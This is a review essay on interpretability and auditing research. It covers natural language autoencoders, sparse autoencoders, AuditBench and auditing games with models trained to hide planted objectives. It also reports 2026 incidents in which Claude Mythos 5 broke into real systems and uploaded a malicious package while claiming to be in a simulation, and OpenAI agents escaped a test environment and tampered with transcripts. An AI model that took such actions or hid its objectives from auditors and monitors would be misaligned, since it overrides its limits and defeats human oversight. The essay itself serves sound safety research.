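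- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a casual request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence that the measure changes in the right direction. But the steering result is partly what we would expect from any tool that can read the direction the researchers added. An exam-style question may also leave traces in the activations that lead the verbalizer to write about a test, whether or not the model had concluded that it was being tested. The grader is meant to exclude descriptions that only mention an exam format, but the distinction was hard to draw.

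The percentages don't show how confident the model was, and the method can miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in its writing, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample from a very long response. Even tokens right next to the model's written remark about being tested could have descriptions that didn't mention a test.

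Researchers could also just ask the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but they worry that the question could prompt the model to reach a conclusion it hadn't reached earlier, or that the model could answer dishonestly. They think the verbalizer is less vulnerable to these problems because it sees only one activation at a time and its training rewards a complete description. Both reasons are plausible, but they are arguments about how the tool should behave rather than experimental results.

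### Confabulation

NLAs often confabulate, meaning that their descriptions include made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Confabulation is a serious problem for a tool whose main purpose is to describe things nobody can see.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on ordinary documents and used another model to check the NLA's claims against the text. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the passage. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore focus on the themes in the NLA's descriptions and give more weight to claims that recur.

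A weaker check is to delete a claim from the description and see whether the reconstructor's output gets worse, as it should if the claim reflects the activation. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat with more training.

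All of these checks test claims about the input text, which anyone can read. They can't confirm a claim that the model wanted to mislead its grader, because no text records what the model wanted. A claim's recurrence across tokens might not help either, since a verbalizer that tends to explain some code as deception could suggest it at every token. SAEs and probes are simpler calculations, so they are less likely to produce made-up explanations of this kind.

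Asking a direct question about an activation may produce less reliable answers. The researchers also trained versions of the verbalizer to answer such questions. Rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%, and they sometimes gave confident but invented answers. When an NLA mentions Russian and nobody has asked about languages, no question has suggested that answer.

Another safeguard is to compare an NLA with a different kind of tool. Anthropic uses the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. If the NLA and the T-lens point to the same concept, Anthropic's investigators regard that as meaningful evidence that the activation contains it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a similar tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts at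 intermediate layers by averaging how small changes to activations affect later calculations. Their version sorts activations into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. They present the work as preliminary, but in their tests this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### The 2026 incidents

Several serious failures in 2026 gave researchers a chance to use these tools on real problems. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of the incidents. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the first scan had missed. A wider search of 481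 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Interpretability was therefore used after the discovery, to help explain it. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The NLA and T-lens evidence "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

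Simpler experiments produced stronger evidence. When Anthropic showed the tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, the investigators added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that possibility 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but was no less likely to continue. The investigators said they trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than their interpretability results, because researchers have more experience with the first two.

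But written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour.

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. A reliable measure of unverbalized evaluation awareness would help settle the disagreement.

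OpenAI seems to have used interpretability even less when investigating its own incident. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in them. METR had to rely largely on transcripts, even though it found that the agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Outside investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

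By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. Probes take little enough compute for this, but they are built to detect problems chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved towards practical problems a year earlier, and its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

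Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team would concentrate on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't verbalize and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey cites the system card reporting Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In those tests, Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

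Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

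## Whether interpretability finds more than ordinary testing

In the investigations described above, researchers combined interpretability with transcripts, reruns and searches of the training data, so it is hard to tell how much the interpretability added. Measuring that takes a controlled comparison of how often the same investigator finds the flaw in the same model with and without an interpretability tool. Even without the tool, the investigator can often find the flaw by questioning the model.

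### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made this comparison on a large scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways. Half the models learned from example conversations that show the behaviour, and half from invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, some only by having them imitate evasive answers and others with a stricter procedure that also penalised confessions. They report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step, and on about 2% after the stricter procedure.

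The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With conversation alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. These are some of the results when it had an extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate | Difference from conversation alone |
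|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

Honesty steering is a white-box method, meaning it uses the model's internals. It adds a direction to the activations meant to make the model more honest. The other four are black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer. "Scaffolded" means a second model writes many varied prompts for the technique and runs them all. Without scaffolding, these three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%,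 no better than conversation alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and the logit lens converts an activation from the middle of the network into predicted words. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stricter training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Interpretability helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, and even on those models the scaffolded black-box tools did better.

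The choice of baseline matters because an SAE can beat conversation and still do worse than other methods. For example, some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

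Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence when no agent was involved. They found that some tools passed this check but still didn't help agents, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. Agents often neglected a tool. For example, they never tried unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Noisy tools also distracted agents. Under honesty steering, for example, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

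Sometimes the agents had good evidence but couldn't form the right hypothesis from it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE evidence included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the original Llama model, before anyone planted anything in it. The results are therefore better evidence of how much these tools help an agent of modest ability than of what the activations contain.

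### An auditing game with human teams

AuditBench automates the auditing game, a kind of experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran with human teams in 2025. Marks's group wanted to plant a hidden objective that could plausibly arise in practice. Chatbots often learn from a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot might learn to exploit them even when it has information indicating that users wouldn't want it to.

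The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes with chocolate in them and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. It began exploiting those five too, along with new biases described in news articles in its prompt. This is strong evidence that it had learned the general objective of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective.

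Four teams then investigated:

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's parameters, training data, SAEs | SAEs and prefilling, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model's parameters and training data, no SAEs | Prefilling, then keyword searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
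| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The fastest team used an SAE, but the comparison is unfair. Anthropic had planned a single team with SAEs. One member, in New York, solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others in California had woken up, so the organisers split the team in two. Team 1's time is therefore the best result from a larger group, and the rest of that group took longer than the team without SAEs.

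Access to the training data better explains which teams succeeded. All three successful teams solved the game by finding the invented documents, about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in one of the collections they received. Team 3 could have examined the model's internals but never did. Its main advantage over Team 4 was the data, although Team 4 also differed in being made up of researchers from outside Anthropic.

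Even Team 1's success may not have depended much on access to the model's internals. The team's researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through almost 200 active features before reaching the right one. The invented documents were among the texts that activated this feature most strongly, so the researcher found them through it. Anthropic later used the same sentence in a semantic search, which looks for texts with a similar meaning and needs no access to the audited model. One of the invented documents ranked 20th in the results.

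The SAE succeeded in some cases where semantic search failed. When the researchers ran the model on a conversation in which it put chocolate in a recipe, a feature for reward-model biases was active, whereas searching the training data for similar conversations usually turned up nothing useful. This suggests the SAE had captured a connection inside the model that wasn't visible in the wording. But the researchers tried this after the game, when they already knew what to look for.

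### Repeating the audit with AI agents

Later researchers gave the same model to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on text without them. This supports the suspicion that the SAE had mainly been a way of searching the data.

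Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text without the documents. Agents with the NLA could now find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and applied the NLA to the response, and the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "known reward model biases". The SAE, which lacked a feature for the broader idea, didn't reliably help in any version of the experiment.

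This is one of the better results for interpretability, because conversation alone had not been enough. But the NLA had advantages. It began as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained information from the invented documents. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to examine. NLAs trained on a later layer revealed some individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor looking for an unknown failure wouldn't know which layer to choose.

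The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual behaviours that agents found. When agents could search only the collection containing the invented documents, they did so well that the NLA added nothing. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did worse when they also had data from later stages of training, because they tended to assume that the problem had started in those stages.

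### What planted failures can show

Success in all these experiments also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would have to come from something other than how often the models displayed it.

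Activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the first models' outputs to pass on the quirks. It was 10.8% for models that learned the quirk during a realistic stage of chatbot training, with the relevant examples mixed into the usual data. No training method was consistently the easiest to audit across quirks and tools.

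These results suggest that the usual planted failures are too easy to find. Researchers can often reveal the failure by subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's, even on text unrelated to the failure. Like the winning methods in the trojan competition, this method requires an unaltered copy of the model.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours and found that the training had often damaged the models' general abilities. One model showed its planted behaviour as often as a less damaged version did, but repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool might therefore fail to find a planted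 flaw because the model is damaged in other ways.

A 40% success rate on planted failures doesn't mean that a tool will find 40% of natural ones; the true rate could be higher or lower. A comparison between two tools on the same models is more trustworthy, especially if the result holds across several training methods. The advantage of scaffolded prompting, for example, held across most of AuditBench, but not for the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stricter secrecy training, where no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

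### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tool on natural behaviours. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, gives a model prompts taken mostly from real conversations and collects 30 responses to each. Another model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

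In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was given a short piece of code containing a function called "randomNum", with parameters named "max" and "min". The model described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the mistakes.

CHIVE produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma from 4,714 prompts without using interpretability, at about $1.90 per investigation. This makes it a strong baseline for discovering unknown behaviours, but it covers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses, which excludes rare failures.

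Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test interpretability tools. They showed agents a transcript and a proposed edit, such as renaming the parameters, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The researchers scored the agents by AUROC, the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with other agents and a second model.

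The tools influenced the agents' answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For the "randomNum" error, the NLA's description helped by mentioning a number "between min and max", but other outputs were misleading or left out important information. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit made a difference.

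This may explain the contrast with planted failures. When a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural error is often visible in the conversation, but it is hard to tell which of many details is responsible.

Defenders of interpretability often say it is meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore revisited four of the published NLA case studies, including the one in which Claude switched languages. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For the language switching, the cause that the NLA had helped to find, mismatched training data, was among the first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing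 easier, but the result still weakens the claim that anyone needed an NLA to think of that cause.

The test is limited to behaviours that prompt edits can explain, because its answers come from editing prompts. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a summary of the same research, acknowledges that Anthropic's published audits deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may be easier to read from activations. It points out that most of those case studies don't compare the tool with someone just reading the transcript. It recommends treating causal claims based on a tool's output as only suggestive.

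### Is discovery a different task?

The argument over sparse autoencoders began before most of these tests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had failed to detect harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), a task where they might have had an advantage. A linear probe, a simple classifier, was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

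The team gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because it had seen other negative results. It also reasoned that if SAEs were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later raised a more basic concern. In an artificial setting with known true features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

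Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues more broadly in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of parameters into an explanation a person can grasp. He adds that any such summary would lose the edge cases, where the dangers often are. This is a serious objection to relying on a complete explanation of a model, but a tool for finding failures only has to provide a few good leads. Hendrycks favours studying and controlling patterns of activity across many units, so he isn't arguing against looking inside models.

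The reply most relevant to unknown failures is *Position* (2025), which accepts the negative results but argues that they concern the wrong task. In DeepMind's experiment, the researchers already had the concept of harmful intent and labelled examples of it. A probe is hard to beat under those conditions. But an SAE doesn't need a concept chosen in advance, so it could reveal, for example, an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions.

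This distinction is correct, and DeepMind's own experience partly supports it. Its SAEs quickly revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results from simple baselines when looking for misleading correlations and poor data. The later audits were also discovery tasks, and SAEs added little in AuditBench or in the repeated audits of Anthropic's model. SAEs may be better suited to discovery than to detection, but so far they have rarely beaten the alternatives at discovery either.

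Marks also objected that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a probe on DeepMind's test. He thinks strong results from simple baselines should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole, not just for SAEs. He estimates that finding problems nobody anticipated accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't get data that isolates it. For example, they might want to know whether a model gives the answer it represents as correct or the one it predicts a person will believe.

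DeepMind's team also took a practical direction. Smith and colleagues planned to compare models before and after training, study models with planted deception, and interpret models that reason in writing. They kept SAEs for debugging mysterious failures. In its later essay on pragmatic interpretability, the team judged progress by concrete tasks, much as Casper had asked in 2023.

Marks, who supervised the CHIVE research, gives an example of a problem that behavioural tests can hardly detect. A model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it has recognised that it is being tested. To check this with behavioural tests, researchers would need a scenario in which the model appears to have a chance to kill a person, and such scenarios are very difficult to make realistic. Researchers would also have no independent way to confirm an interpretability tool's findings about this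 problem, which is why Karvonen and colleagues want tools to be shown to work first on questions whose answers people can check.
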